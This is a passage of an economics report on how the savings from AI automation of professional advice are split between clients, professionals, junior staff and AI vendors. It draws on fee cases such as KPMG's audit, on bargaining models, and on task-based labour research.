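# Who gains when AI automates professional advice: fees and bargaining power in medicine, law and finance

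## How professionals are paid, and what AI leaves to divide

Doctors, lawyers, auditors and financial advisers sell judgment, such as a diagnosis, a contract, an opinion on a company's accounts or a plan for someone's savings. They can often charge more than their time alone would cost because clients can seldom tell good advice from bad, the law reserves some of the work for licensed people, and good substitutes are scarce. Generative AI now does part of the work, mostly reading, drafting and record-keeping. This lowers the professional's cost of doing the same job, and this report examines who gets the savings.

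In 2025, KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, argued with its own auditor over who should keep the savings from AI. KPMG International, the UK body that coordinates the firm's national partnerships, buys its audit from a smaller rival, Grant Thornton UK. As The Irish Times reported in *KPMG pressed its auditor to pass on AI cost savings* (2026), KPMG told Grant Thornton to pass on the savings and threatened to find a new auditor if the fee did not drop significantly. The fee fell 14%, from $416,000 for the 2024 audit to $357,000 for 2025.

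How much of that cut AI explains is unclear. KPMG also argued that its books were not especially complicated, and that Grant Thornton knew them well enough after several years to work faster. KPMG's negotiator, Michaela Peisger, was a long-time audit partner who knew what an audit takes. Ideagen Audit Analytics, which tracks company disclosures, found that average audit fees had risen over the previous year in all but one of the European countries it surveyed, while audit firms were spending heavily on AI. Grant Thornton said its fees cover the technology as well as the people.

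### Rent, pricing power and pass-through

Economic rent is pay or profit above the amount that would keep a professional doing the work. If a surgeon earns $500,000 a year but would stay in surgery for $350,000, the rent is $150,000. Nobody can observe the lower figure directly, and over a whole career it has to include a return on many years of training, so a high fee alone does not prove that a professional earns rent.

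Pricing power is the ability to charge more than cost without losing most of one's clients. A professional's pricing power depends largely on the client's best alternative to hiring them, which may be a cheaper provider, an AI tool, or doing nothing. As a client, KPMG said its alternative was another audit firm.

Pass-through is the share of a cost saving that reaches the buyer as a lower price. If AI takes $1,000 off the cost of a job and the price falls by $600, pass-through is 60%. It can exceed 100%, because a client with a strong alternative can push the price down by more than the saving, and the excess comes out of the professional's existing margin. The fee Grant Thornton charged KPMG fell by $59,000, but only Grant Thornton knows how much AI saved it, so outsiders cannot calculate the pass-through.

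AI therefore leaves two sums to divide, the new saving and the rent that professionals were already collecting. If AI gives clients a better alternative, it can reduce that rent even on jobs where it saves the professional nothing.

### Where the rents come from

The standard account of why advice is hard to buy comes from the economist Kenneth Arrow's *Uncertainty and the Welfare Economics of Medical Care* (1963). Arrow pointed out that buyers of most products know less than the maker about how to produce them but about as much about what they are good for. Patients know less than the doctor about both, because they cannot predict what a treatment will do for them and serious illness is too rare in one life to learn from repetition. Economists call it an information asymmetry when the seller of advice knows more than the buyer about what the buyer needs. This gap also makes the advice hard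 to value, since a patient who could work out exactly what the doctor's knowledge was worth would already have that knowledge. So patients delegate decisions to the doctor and rely on the doctor's professional ethics to protect them.

Arrow added in a footnote that the economic effect of the knowledge gap between doctor and patient depends on what both believe about it. He wrote that at some point in the past, doctors may not have known much more than their patients. On this reasoning, a chatbot could change how clients behave by making them feel informed, whether or not its answers were right.

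With a credence good, the buyer cannot judge whether the service was necessary, or how good it was, even after receiving it. *The Economics of Credence Goods*, by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, contrasts such goods with clothes, which a shopper can inspect before paying, and wine, which a buyer can judge by drinking it. The idea of credence goods goes back to Darby and Karni's *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973). Car repair is the usual example. The car runs again, but the owner does not know whether it needed the new engine.

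Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, separated the ways a seller can exploit this:

- Undertreatment: the car needs a new engine and the mechanic only adjusts the old one.
- Overtreatment: the car needs an adjustment and the mechanic replaces the engine.
- Overcharging: the car needs an adjustment and gets one, and the bill is for an engine.

Undertreatment and overtreatment waste resources, while overcharging only moves money from buyer to seller, at least until wary customers start putting off repairs. A law firm overtreats when it researches points that could never matter to the case, and overcharges when it bills ten hours for six hours' work.

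Which of these is possible depends on what the client can check. A car owner who asks to see the replaced part makes overcharging difficult. A mechanic who is paid only if the car runs cannot undertreat. Sellers are tempted to overtreat mainly when they cannot overcharge, because billing for an engine without fitting one is cheaper than fitting one.

There is evidence of overtreatment, though much of what Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite is old and comes from medicine. In one Swiss study, the average person was a third more likely than a doctor, or a member of a doctor's family, to undergo one of seven major operations. Doctors' families may be healthier, so overtreatment may not explain the whole gap. The health economist Victor Fuchs estimated that 10% more surgeons per head led to about 3% more operations.

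The theory does not quite support the conclusion that ignorant clients make experts rich. A small numerical market from *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) shows why. Four experts compete for four clients. Each client is equally likely to have a small problem or a big one, and solving it is worth 10 to the client. The cheap treatment costs the expert 2 and fixes only small problems; the expensive one costs 6 and fixes both. A client who does not go to an expert gets 1.6.

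If nothing restrains the experts and they care only about money, each of them will give everyone the cheap treatment and charge the higher of their two prices. Clients foresee this and will pay at most 3. Experts earn 1 per client, and clients earn 2 on average because half of them are left with their problem unsolved. If clients can verify which treatment they got, competition sets the prices at 3 for the cheap treatment and 7 for the expensive one. The markup is 1 either way, so experts have no reason to cheat. They still earn 1 per client, while clients earn 5 on average.

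Clients' ignorance hurts them badly in this market but doesn't benefit the experts, because four experts are competing on price. On the same numbers, with verifiable treatment and prices in whole units, a lone expert could charge 6 and 10, earn 4 per client, and leave clients with 2, barely more than they would get by staying away. Experts earn rent from knowing more than their clients when something also keeps clients from shopping around.

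The information asymmetry itself weakens price competition. The Incidental Economist, a health economics blog, argues that buyers who cannot tell what they are getting also cannot tell whether it is worth the price, so we should expect less price competition for credence goods than for clothes or wine. Insurance weakens competition further, because an insured patient gains little by finding a cheaper doctor. Professional norms also weaken it. In the medicine that Arrow described, doctors frowned on price competition and hardly advertised.

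The other part is reserved work, the tasks that only a licensed professional may legally perform or sign. According to Arrow, licensing raises the price by limiting how many people can enter the profession. It also shuts out imperfect substitutes, people with less training who could do part of the job, so expensive doctors spend time on tasks that need only a fraction of what they know. He suggested immunization centers that would not necessarily need doctors. An AI tool that can handle the routine part of a case is a substitute of this kind, and a licensing law can keep it out in the same way.

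Economists have long disagreed about whether licensing exists to enrich the licensed. Milton Friedman and Simon Kuznets attributed doctors' higher incomes to restricted entry. Arrow thought their calculations were tenuous and found it more plausible that the public wanted a guarantee of quality, although existing doctors no doubt liked the result. A license does not protect a firm from its licensed rivals, however. UK law lets only registered auditors sign a statutory audit, but several firms qualify, so KPMG, as an audit client, could credibly threaten to switch to another.

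### Four ways of charging

Professionals mostly charge in one of four ways, and the choice determines what happens to the price when the work gets faster and nobody renegotiates.

Large law firms traditionally bill by the hour. When work takes fewer hours, the bill shrinks, as long as the lawyer records time honestly and doesn't raise the rate. Under both the Supreme Court of Virginia's *Legal Ethics Opinion 1901* and the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, lawyers have an ethical duty to base hourly fees only on time they actually spent. They can still raise the rate. The realized rate, which is the amount per hour that a firm collects after discounts and write-offs, is a better measure of such increases than the published rate, which can climb while clients bargain down what they pay.

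Under a **fixed fee**, the client pays an agreed sum for the whole job. If the work gets faster, the professional keeps the saving until the fee is renegotiated, but also bears the loss when a job runs long. The American Bar Association's view was that when AI makes a legal task much quicker, charging the old flat fee may be unreasonable. LLRX's *Artificial Intelligence, ABA Formal Opinion 512 And Access To Justice* criticized that passage. Virginia's state bar took a different view in a draft opinion quoted by Boleman (2025) in *Bar proposes ethics opinion on generative AI*. Under the draft, less time does not imply a proportionately lower fee, because lawyers invest in learning the tools and clients still get their judgment. The state's Supreme Court approved the opinion in November 2025.

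A fee schedule is a list of prices that an insurer or government pays for each medical service. Say the listed price of a visit is $100 and a visit takes 20 minutes. If AI handles the notes and the visit takes 15 minutes, the insurer still pays $100, and the doctor's revenue rises from $300 to $400 an hour, provided there are enough patients to fill the time. The insurer's total spending then rises, at least for a while, because it is paying for more visits. It comes down only if the insurer revises the list.

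Many financial advisers charge an asset-based fee, a yearly percentage of the money they manage for the client. At 1%, a client with $800,000 pays $8,000 a year whether the adviser spends 20 hours on the account or 12. If rising markets increase the portfolio by 10%, the fee becomes $8,800 with no extra work.

Of these, only hourly billing lowers the price automatically. Under the others, the client or insurer has to ask for a lower price and have some means of getting it.

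### One matter, several outcomes

A law firm that bills 100 hours of staff time at $500 an hour charges the client $50,000. If the staff cost the firm $200 an hour, it spends $20,000 on them and has a margin of $30,000. That margin also has to cover offices, insurance and the partners' own time, so not all of it is profit, let alone rent.

The firm now adopts an AI tool that cuts the work to 70 hours, and pays the AI vendor $2,000 to use it on this matter. Staff cost falls by $6,000, so the firm saves $4,000 after the tool fee.

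| Pricing | Client pays | Firm's margin if freed staff move to other work | Firm's margin if freed staff sit idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI, $500 an hour | $50,000 | $30,000 | – |
| With AI, $500 an hour | $35,000 | $19,000 | $13,000 |
| With AI, about $657 an hour | $46,000 | $30,000 | $24,000 |
| With AI, fixed fee of $50,000 | $50,000 | $34,000 | $28,000 |

If the firm keeps its rate unchanged, the client's bill drops by $15,000 while the firm's costs drop by $4,000. Pass-through is 375%, and the other $11,000 comes out of the firm's margin. A firm in this position has a reason to raise its rate, move to fixed fees, or adopt the tool slowly.

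A fixed fee reverses the result. The client pays what it paid before and the firm keeps the whole $4,000.

At about $657 an hour, the firm is no better or worse off than before and the client gets the whole $4,000 saving, even though the rate has risen 31%. At about $714, the client is back to paying $50,000. Between those two rates, both sides gain, and the rate they settle on depends on how good each side's alternative is. Rising hourly rates are therefore weak evidence about who is gaining from AI unless one also knows how the hours changed.

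All of this assumes that the firm redeploys the freed staff at the same pay, so that their 30 hours stop being a cost of this matter. If there is no other work for them, the firm goes on paying them, and the last column applies. Even a fixed fee then leaves the firm $2,000 worse off than before it bought the tool. If other clients are waiting and will pay $500 for each of those 30 hours, the firm earns another $9,000 elsewhere. With the $19,000 in the second row, that makes $28,000, and the firm's only loss from keeping its old rate is the tool fee. How law firms price will therefore depend heavily on whether they have this unmet demand.

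The $2,000 tool fee is probably high for now. Bloomberg Government's *Here Is How Big Law Is Preparing to Pay for the AI* cites a Citi survey in which large law firms had spent 0.11% of their revenue on generative AI, equivalent to $55 on a $50,000 matter. That average includes a lot of work done without AI, and an innovation chief at one top-50 firm expected costs to rise in 2026 and 2027. With a $55 fee, the saving to divide would be nearly $6,000.

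Some banks have started to expect a share of what their law firms save by using AI. Adam Meshel, global head of legal at Citigroup, told the Financial Times that the bank expects the cost per transaction to fall significantly when AI reduces the hours on a matter; his remarks appear in Marginal Revolution's *And it begins…(a good start…)* (2026). Citigroup had begun asking firms that bid for its work how much AI was saving them. Goldman Sachs asked its law firms the same question and expected a share of the savings, according to eDiscovery Today's *Wall Street Banks* (2026).

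### Who could gain

Clients can gain through lower bills, or through better work at the old price. In medicine, much of the benefit of a lower price would go to insurers, and patients would gain only if their premiums or their own share of the bill fell. Professionals can gain by keeping their prices while working less, or by handling more cases. Junior staff could gain or lose. The 30 hours that disappear in the example are theirs, and the example protects them by assuming that they move to other work at the same pay. In a large law firm, the equity partners, who own the business, profit from the gap between what clients pay for a junior's hour and what the junior costs, which is $300 in the example. They lose that profit when billable hours disappear, but they gain when they can do fixed-fee work in fewer hours. AI vendors collect the tool fee, which in the example is a third of the $6,000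 in staff cost, and a vendor with few competitors could charge more.

There are three main views of who will gain. One is that clients will, because AI gives them a cheaper alternative and a way to check the advice, and competition among professionals will then lower fees. Another is that professionals will keep their pricing power, because clients will still need a licensed and accountable person, and because most payment arrangements do not lower the price when the work gets faster. The third is that the gains will go to AI vendors, firm owners and senior professionals, who control the tools and the client relationships, while clients receive little of the money and junior staff lose work.

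## The case that clients will gain

Richard Susskind, who writes about law and technology, and his son Daniel, an economist, argue in *The Future of the Professions* (2018) that professions exist because nobody can know everything. They say society struck a "grand bargain" with doctors, lawyers and other professionals, who get exclusive rights to certain work and in return maintain a body of knowledge and apply it for everyone else. The Susskinds think this bargain now works badly. Most people cannot afford a first-rate professional, or any professional. The methods are old-fashioned, outsiders struggle to follow the work (sometimes, the Susskinds suspect, by design), and the best experts serve a lucky few.

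The Susskinds split a case into tasks and find many that are routine enough for a less qualified person or a machine, though professionals tend to think of a case as indivisible. They expect professionals to lose tasks gradually and move into new roles for some years, until machines and people with quite different training do most of the work.

They list six ways to share expertise without a traditional firm or hospital. Doctors can see patients through an online platform. A nurse practitioner with a diagnostic system can do work that once required a doctor. Specialists can write their knowledge into software for lay people, as Richard Susskind did in 1988 with Phillip Capper, the leading expert on a UK law about hidden damage. Their program told users whether the law applied to them and when it was too late to sue. Patients can also pool their experience, as more than 600,000 have on the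 website PatientsLikeMe. Designers can build rules into everyday digital systems, so that people follow them without needing advice. The most radical way is for machines to produce the advice with no expert involved.

Many professionals reply that their work takes judgment that a machine cannot exercise. The Susskinds call this the AI fallacy, the mistake of supposing that a machine must think like an expert to match one. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by examining up to 330 million moves a second, which is nothing like how Kasparov played. Clients ask for judgment because they are uncertain, and the Susskinds think a machine that handles the uncertainty better can meet that need. According to LLRX's *Richard Susskind on AI for Lawyers* (2025), a review of his latest book, Richard Susskind thinks clients want outcomes and do not mind if a machine reaches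 them differently. On ABA Journal's podcast *The Modern Law Library*, he warned lawyers not to overestimate clients' attachment to a human lawyer when all clients want is to stay out of legal trouble.

The Susskinds' evidence is mostly about what systems can do and how many people use them. When they wrote, for example, almost 48 million Americans were preparing their tax returns with online software. We cannot infer from that figure what accountants charged everyone else, which depends on how clients and experts bargain.

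### How a better alternative lowers the fee

A standard way to model a negotiated price is to work out what the two sides gain by dealing with each other, and then split it. Let *v* be the value of the service to the client and *c* the expert's cost of providing it. Let *a* be the client's alternative, meaning what the client would be left with, after paying for it, without this expert. The joint gain is then *v* − *a* − *c*. If the expert gets a share *b* of that gain, the price is

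price = *c* + *b*(*v* − *a* − *c*)

For example, a service might be worth $10,000 to the client and cost the expert $2,000 to provide. If the client has no alternative and the two sides split the gain equally (*b* = 0.5), the price is $6,000. AI can lower the price by cutting the expert's cost to $1,000, giving the client an alternative worth $4,000, or both.

| | Price | Expert's margin | Client's net gain |
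|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $6,000 | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| AI only cuts the expert's cost | $5,500 | $4,500 | $4,500 |
| AI only improves the client's alternative | $4,000 | $2,000 | $6,000 |
| AI does both | $3,500 | $2,500 | $6,500 |

When AI only cuts costs, the client and the expert split the $1,000 saving equally, so pass-through is 50%. When AI only improves the client's alternative to hiring the expert, the client gains $2,000 and the expert's margin falls by the same amount.

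The difference is larger when the expert has more bargaining power. If the expert takes 90% of the gain, the price before AI is $9,200. Cutting the expert's cost by $1,000 lowers the price by only $100, while the $4,000 alternative lowers it by $3,600. Clients with the least bargaining power therefore gain almost nothing when the expert becomes more efficient, but a lot when they have an alternative to the expert. The case that clients will gain depends mostly on their having that alternative.

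In the third row of the table, the client still hires the expert, because paying $4,000 for something worth $10,000 leaves a gain of $6,000, compared with $4,000 from the alternative. The AI tool's availability lowers the fee even though the client never uses it. KPMG did much the same when it threatened to leave its auditor and then stayed.

Clients who would never make such a threat can also benefit if the expert charges everyone the same fee. Suppose the expert in the example cannot tell clients apart and posts a single take-it-or-leave-it price. Clients with the $4,000 alternative will pay up to $6,000, and the others up to $10,000. A fee of $6,000 earns a profit of $4,000 from every client, while a fee of $10,000 earns $8,000 but only from clients with no alternative. If more than half of the clients have the alternative, the lower fee is more profitable, and clients without the alternative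 pay it too. If fewer than half do, the expert keeps the fee at $10,000 and loses the clients who have the alternative, so the remaining clients gain nothing. The benefit also disappears if the expert can work out who has an alternative and quote them a separate price.

Some gains would never show up in fees. If a will is worth $1,500 to someone and a lawyer cannot draw it up for less than $2,000, they will not do business at any price. An AI tool that leaves this person $500 better off takes no work from any lawyer. Since the Susskinds' main complaint is that most people have no access to professionals at all, gains of this kind may be the largest they have in mind.

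The price of the tool also matters, because *a* is what the client has left after paying for it. If the AI vendor charged $3,000 for the $4,000 alternative, *a* would be $1,000, and the expert could charge $5,500. The Susskinds warned of this danger, saying that large technology companies could replace the professions as gatekeepers and put up new barriers. In a lecture at Gresham College, Daniel Susskind (2026) was still optimistic about AI and work but listed the growing political power of those companies as a problem.

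### Cheap second opinions

A better-informed client can also make overcharging less profitable. Suppose an honest bill leaves the expert a margin of $4,000, and padding it would add $2,000. An expert who pads the bill risks losing the whole job, because the client can buy a second opinion that reveals the padding and then hire an honest competitor. Dishonest experts would pad every bill if nobody checked, but if everybody checked, nobody would pad and checking would waste money. In the end some clients check and some experts pad, and the average saving from a check equals its cost.

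If padding adds $2,000 to a bill, a client who buys a $500 second opinion breaks even when experts pad 25% of bills, because 25% of $2,000 is $500. If an AI tool does the same check for $20, the client breaks even when experts pad only 1% of bills. Clients who never check also benefit, because experts don't know who will check and so have less reason to pad anyone's bill.

Missing some padded bills does little harm in this example. Even if the tool misses half of them, the share of padded bills rises only to 2%. False alarms do more harm, because an expert who may lose the client over an honest bill has less reason to send one. The example also assumes that clients pay for padding themselves, which insured patients mostly do not, and that an outsider can check a bill. It is much harder to check whether a patient needed an operation or whether a lawyer missed an argument. Only trials and court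 records can show how well clients using AI make these checks in practice.

### Letting less-trained people do the work

AI might also give clients someone cheaper to hire, by helping a nurse or a paralegal do work that now goes to a doctor or a lawyer. Autor (2024), a labor economist at MIT, argued in *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class* that earlier computers automated clerical jobs and made professionals' decisions more valuable by making information easier to get. AI could do the reverse by guiding people with some training through decisions that only elite experts make now. This could weaken doctors' and lawyers' monopoly power and lower the cost of health care and legal help. Autor said this outcome was attainable but did not forecast it.

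Autor's main example, nurse practitioners, does not involve AI. They are registered nurses with an additional master's degree who diagnose patients and prescribe drugs, which only physicians used to do. Their number in the US nearly tripled between 2011 and 2022, to about 224,000. Electronic records helped them make better decisions, but Autor gives most of the credit to the nurses and doctors who set up training programs and certification from the 1960s on and got the rules changed despite opposition from the American Medical Association.

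In February 2024, Autor did not think AI would let untrained people do dangerous work safely. He compared it to a YouTube video on replacing a fuse box, which is useful to someone who knows about wiring but a fire hazard for anyone else. Models have improved a great deal since then, so people may well need less training to use them for such work.

Experimental evidence supports the idea that AI helps weaker workers most. In one experiment that Autor describes, ChatGPT cut the time professionals spent on writing tasks by 40%, and the least effective writers who had it did about as well as the median writer without it. But results from a single job may not carry over to the whole economy. *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (2025) shows why with a model in which a job combines two tasks. If the same people are better at both tasks and AI takes over one, they keep their advantage in the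 other, and inequality rises.

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, call tools of this kind "expertise-leveling" and think they usually make established experts' skills less scarce, unless those experts can move to harder cases. Their example is ride-hailing, which opened up a closed occupation. Between 2000 and 2018, the number of US taxi drivers and chauffeurs rose by about 60%, and their average earnings fell relative to other workers'. Passengers and new drivers gained. But the apps removed both the need to know the streets and the need for a taxi medallion, so the example does not show what happens when the knowledge becomes easy to get but the legal restriction stays.

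Acemoglu and colleagues cite this mixed effect on workers as a reason not to call such tools clearly pro-worker. The economist Joshua Gans objected in *wtf is pro worker ai* that education also makes expertise less scarce. People who could read once benefited greatly from having a rare skill, but nobody thinks universal schooling was bad for workers. The two sides hardly disagree about who gains from professional advice, since both expect wider access to expertise to reduce the premium that incumbents earn.

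### The simplification model

Althoff and Reichardt (2026), in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, quantify this kind of entry for the US labor market. They describe each worker by five skills (manual, math, social, technical and verbal) and each occupation as a bundle of tasks, using 19,530 task descriptions from O*NET, a US database of occupations. They had language models rate the level of each skill that each task requires, from 1 to 7, because O*NET has no such ratings for individual tasks.

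Workers whose skills fall short of a task's requirements are less productive at it, and the loss grows faster than the shortfall. Althoff and Reichardt estimated this loss from the skills, wages and careers of Americans whom a national survey has followed since 1979. Being one level short in one skill makes a worker 4.3% less productive at a task. Their formula implies a loss of about 16% for two levels and 33% for three.

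In Althoff and Reichardt's model, AI can make workers faster at a task (augmentation), do the task itself (automation), or lower the skill the task requires (simplification). If AI lowers a requirement by one level, a worker who was three levels short becomes about 25% more productive. A worker who was one level short gains less than 5%, and a fully qualified worker gains nothing. The productivity gap between them narrows, and more people can compete for the job.

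Language models also rated how much AI would speed up, automate and simplify each task under slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the moderate scenario, AI saves 25% of workers' time on average, automates 22% of tasks, and most often lowers a skill requirement by one level. The ratio of the 90th-percentile wage to the 10th-percentile wage then falls by 24%, and average wages rise by 28%. The ratio falls by 13% in the slow scenario and 33% in the rapid one. Simplification accounts for the fall in the ratio, and inequality would rise slightly without it. But simplification by itself lowers average wages by about 3%, because people learn less from easier work.

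The model's results differ by profession. Law is among the college majors that lose most relative to others, and total pay in legal occupations grows less than in almost any other group. Among health practitioners who diagnose and treat patients, employment rises by 11% and wages rise by 27%, about as much as the average worker's wages.

Some early evidence supports the mechanism. Since 2022, job advertisements for the occupations that the model predicts AI will simplify most have used fewer specialist terms than those for other occupations. Before ChatGPT, the use of these terms had followed similar trends in both groups.

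However, the model's assumptions make it a poor guide to fees. It assumes perfect competition, so each worker earns exactly what they add to output and nobody has any pricing power to lose. It also has no unemployment, and the cost of changing occupation is the same for every worker and every move. It has no licensing rules. At most, licensing is part of a fixed number for how attractive each occupation is, which AI does not change. Wider entry does lower the relative price of skilled work in the model, but Althoff and Reichardt report wages, not what clients pay, and they leave out business owners' income.

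The wage gain also depends heavily on how readily workers adopt AI. Workers with less education have been slower to take it up, and when Althoff and Reichardt add a cost of adopting it, the 90-10 ratio still falls by 15% but average wages rise by only 0.3%. They inferred that cost from 2024 surveys, so it is probably too high for today's tools.

### When the client cannot replace the expert

The obvious objection to the bargaining formula is that *a* may stay close to zero however good AI gets. If the law requires a licensed person's signature, an unlicensed alternative may be worth nothing. In the example, if the expert's cost then fell from $2,000 to zero, the price would fall only from $6,000 to $5,000, and the expert's margin would rise from $4,000 to $5,000. In *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*, Lovén (2026), a computing researcher at the University of Oulu in Finland,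 argues that clients will do even worse, because the supply of license holders will hold the price where it is while the cost of the work collapses.

The client also has to be able to judge the alternative, which is hard because advice is a credence good whether it comes from a person or a machine. Suppose an AI tool's answer is worth $6,000 to the client if it is right and costs them $4,000 if it is wrong. A client who thinks it is right 80% of the time values it at $4,000, and one who thinks 60% values it at $2,000. A client who thinks 40% values it at nothing, so the expert can charge the full $6,000 again, even if the tool is excellent. Lovén thinks AI makes this problem worse, because it lowers the cost of producing plausible work faster than the cost of verifying it.

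The best reply to the licensing objection is the Susskinds' point that professional work can be split into tasks, so a client doesn't have to replace the whole expert. They could draft a contract with AI and pay any licensed lawyer $1,500 to review it. If the reviewed contract is worth $7,500 to them, this option is worth $6,000 after the fee, and the original lawyer can charge only $3,000. This works only if the review requires a license but the drafting does not, and if some lawyer is willing to take responsibility for a document they did not write.

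Clients cannot judge a human expert's advice very well either, so an AI tool only has to be about as believable as the professional. Large clients such as KPMG are in a better position because they employ people who can judge the advice. The argument is much weaker for a family with a sick parent, who have no one to do this.

Legislators can also change what a license covers. Acemoglu and colleagues consider looser licensing as one possible policy. Nurse practitioners won the right to diagnose and prescribe in a fight with the American Medical Association that began in the 1960s and that Autor called "perhaps never-ending".

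## The case that professionals will keep their pricing power

Professionals may keep their fees even without protection from licensing laws. AI might take over the easier part of their work and leave them the part that few other people can do. It might also draw away the clients who care most about price, and those who stay may accept higher fees. Some professionals could make up for lower fees by serving many more people, although that would protect their income rather than their pricing power.

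### Easy tasks and hard tasks

Between 1980 and 2018, computers took over much of the routine work of American bookkeepers and accounting clerks. Their number fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, rose from $13.07 to $18.17. Computers also took over much of the work of stock and inventory clerks, but the number of these clerks rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million and their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43.

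In *Expertise* (2025), Autor and his MIT colleague Neil Thompson argued that the difference lies in which tasks computers took over. Accounting clerks mostly lost simple tasks, such as basic bookkeeping, and kept those that required problem-solving. Inventory clerks lost tasks that took some training, such as working out prices, and were left mainly with counting, weighing and stocking.

In Autor and Thompson's model, a job is a bundle of tasks, and each worker has to do every task that a machine does not. Someone who can do a hard task can also do easier ones, but not the other way round, so the hardest remaining task determines who can get the job. Every job also includes some tasks that need no training and that machines cannot do.

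If a machine takes over one of the easier tasks in a job, workers have more time for the others and produce more, and because nobody new qualifies for the job, pay rises. If the machine takes over the last task that required training, anyone can do what is left, so people move in from other jobs that need no training and pay falls to the level of those jobs. So as automation advances, pay in a job keeps rising until the machine can do the hardest task, and then drops suddenly.

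Autor and Thompson (2026), in lecture slides also called *Expertise*, summarized the argument with an occupation that loses 25% of its tasks:

| | Machines take the expert tasks | Machines take the inexpert tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Output per worker | Rises | Rises |
| Average expertise of the remaining tasks | Falls | Rises |
| Employment | Rises | Unchanged or falls |
| Wages | Unchanged or fall | Rise |

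The model assumes that the tasks bundled in a job stay together. Autor and Thompson do not model the reason, but think it is probably that splitting tasks between people makes communication harder, or that the tasks have to be done close together in place or time. Professionals tend to file their own travel expense claims, for example, because only they know the reason for each expense. The Susskinds, by contrast, expect professional work to be split up. If a paralegal can draft a contract with AI and a lawyer only has to review it, the paralegal can do the drafting without being able to do the review. The lawyer then has less work to charge for, even though the skill needed for the review is as scarce as before.

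### Measuring expertise by vocabulary

To test the model, Autor and Thompson wanted to measure how much expertise each task requires without relying on their own judgment. They used the fact that experts have special words for things they deal with often and other people rarely do. An economist says "elasticity" where a layperson would need a whole sentence. A task scores as expert if its description uses words that are rare in general and concentrated in a few fields. "Pernicious" is also rare, but it appears in law, medicine and literature, so it is a weaker sign of expertise.

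The word frequencies come from a guide for educators based on 60,000 samples of text. In that guide, "luminance" is almost 1,000 times rarer than "color". Autor and Thompson averaged the scores over the words in each task and then over the tasks in each occupation.

The method makes some mistakes. "Mop" scores as an expert word because people seldom write it, and physicists' tasks score too low when their descriptions combine ordinary words like "test" and "materials". Autor and Thompson partly corrected for this with a list of words that fourth-graders know. Among managers, occupations that score as more expert pay slightly less, probably because descriptions of executive jobs are full of vague phrases such as "prepare plans".

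To identify which tasks had changed, they compared a 1977 government dictionary of occupations with the 2018 edition of O*NET. The two rarely use the same wording, so they had a language model convert each task description into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then matched descriptions with similar numbers. They counted unmatched 1977 tasks as removed and unmatched 2018 tasks as added. Proofreaders, for example, no longer place the proof and the copy side by side on a reading board, but they still correct errors. The number of US proofreaders fell by more than a third between 2000 and 2018, while their pay rose faster than other workers'.

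Autor and Thompson compared expertise and wages across 303 occupations. One standard deviation more expertise was associated with wages 16 log points higher in 1980 (about 18%) and 31 log points higher in 2018 (about 36%). For scale, electricians score about 1.3 standard deviations above proofreaders. Among occupations with similar shares of college graduates, the wage gaps were smaller, at 14 log points in 1980 and 17 in 2018.

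Changes in an occupation's expertise are more relevant to AI. Where expertise rose by a tenth of a standard deviation per decade, wages grew about 1.8% more per decade than in other occupations, and employment grew about 5% less. Over the 38 years, that adds up to about 7% higher pay and a workforce about 18% smaller. Changes in the number of tasks, by contrast, move pay and employment in the same direction. An occupation that gained 10% more tasks had about 3% higher wage growth and about 14% higher employment growth.

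These effects are statistically clear, but the change in expertise on its own explains less than 4% of the differences in wage growth between occupations.

Tasks do not disappear at random, so Autor and Thompson also looked for a cause outside the occupation. Computers mainly replaced routine tasks, which follow explicit rules. By their count, 66% of the tasks that disappeared were routine, compared with 17% of new tasks. They calculated how each occupation's average expertise would have changed if it had lost all the routine tasks it had in 1977. Expertise would have risen in 173 occupations and fallen in 127. Wages grew faster where the predicted rise was larger, and lagged where a fall was predicted. The corresponding effect on employment is clear only after they drop four occupations that collapsed in this period, including telephone operators. They call their evidence "illustrative rather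 than definitive".

When an occupation becomes more expert, its average pay can rise because the same people earn more or because the less skilled ones leave. The difference matters for economic rent because only the first would be a gain for the professionals who stay. Autor and Thompson found signs of both but could not separate them with confidence. Their data also don't include fees, so they could not measure how much of any gain came from clients.

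### What AI takes from a doctor, a lawyer or an adviser

The same task can be expert work in one job and routine work in another. As Lichtinger points out in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps*, a first-year associate at a law firm drafts memos while a partner manages the clients and develops the legal strategy. Drafting is the easy part of the partner's job. An AI tool that drafts well therefore raises the value of the partner's remaining work and removes most of what the associate was hired to do. The case that professionals will keep their pricing power is much stronger for partners than for associates.

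Whether doctors keep their pricing power depends on how much of their work AI can do. Anyone with medical training can easily write up visits, and a doctor who can hand that task to AI has more time for work that few people can do. Diagnosis is one of the hardest things doctors do. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) suggest that if AI can diagnose complex conditions, doctors' wages may fall, and nurse practitioners and physician assistants may earn more by taking on work that rules now often bar them from doing. Autor and Thompson expect medical guilds to resist. A surgeon would be less exposed than a doctor who mainly diagnoses, because AI that reads scans does not perform surgery.

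A financial adviser's paperwork, such as gathering account statements and summarizing meetings, requires little expertise. Choosing investments and planning around taxes take training, and AI can do a good deal of both. But clients may be paying mostly for someone who will talk them out of selling everything when the market crashes. Few people do that well, but it involves no special vocabulary, so Autor and Thompson's measure would probably miss it. Their measure captures technical knowledge much better than trust or persuasion, and professionals who defend their fees usually point to trust.

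Licensing also changes the prediction. In the model, automating expert tasks lowers pay because it lets new people into the profession. If the law keeps them out, licensed professionals become more productive and face no new competition. AI that can do a doctor's hardest tasks could then raise doctors' pay, at least where the price of a visit stays the same.

### Raising prices while losing clients

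Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, describe a different way for fees to hold up. In their model, a premium law firm competes with a cheaper rival for companies' outside legal work. Clients worry about errors and confidentiality, so they allow AI on some matters and forbid it on others. The expected harm grows with the money at stake. If a client thinks AI is worth $10,000 on any matter and expects the harm to cost 1% of the amount at stake, it will allow AI on matters worth up to $1 million.

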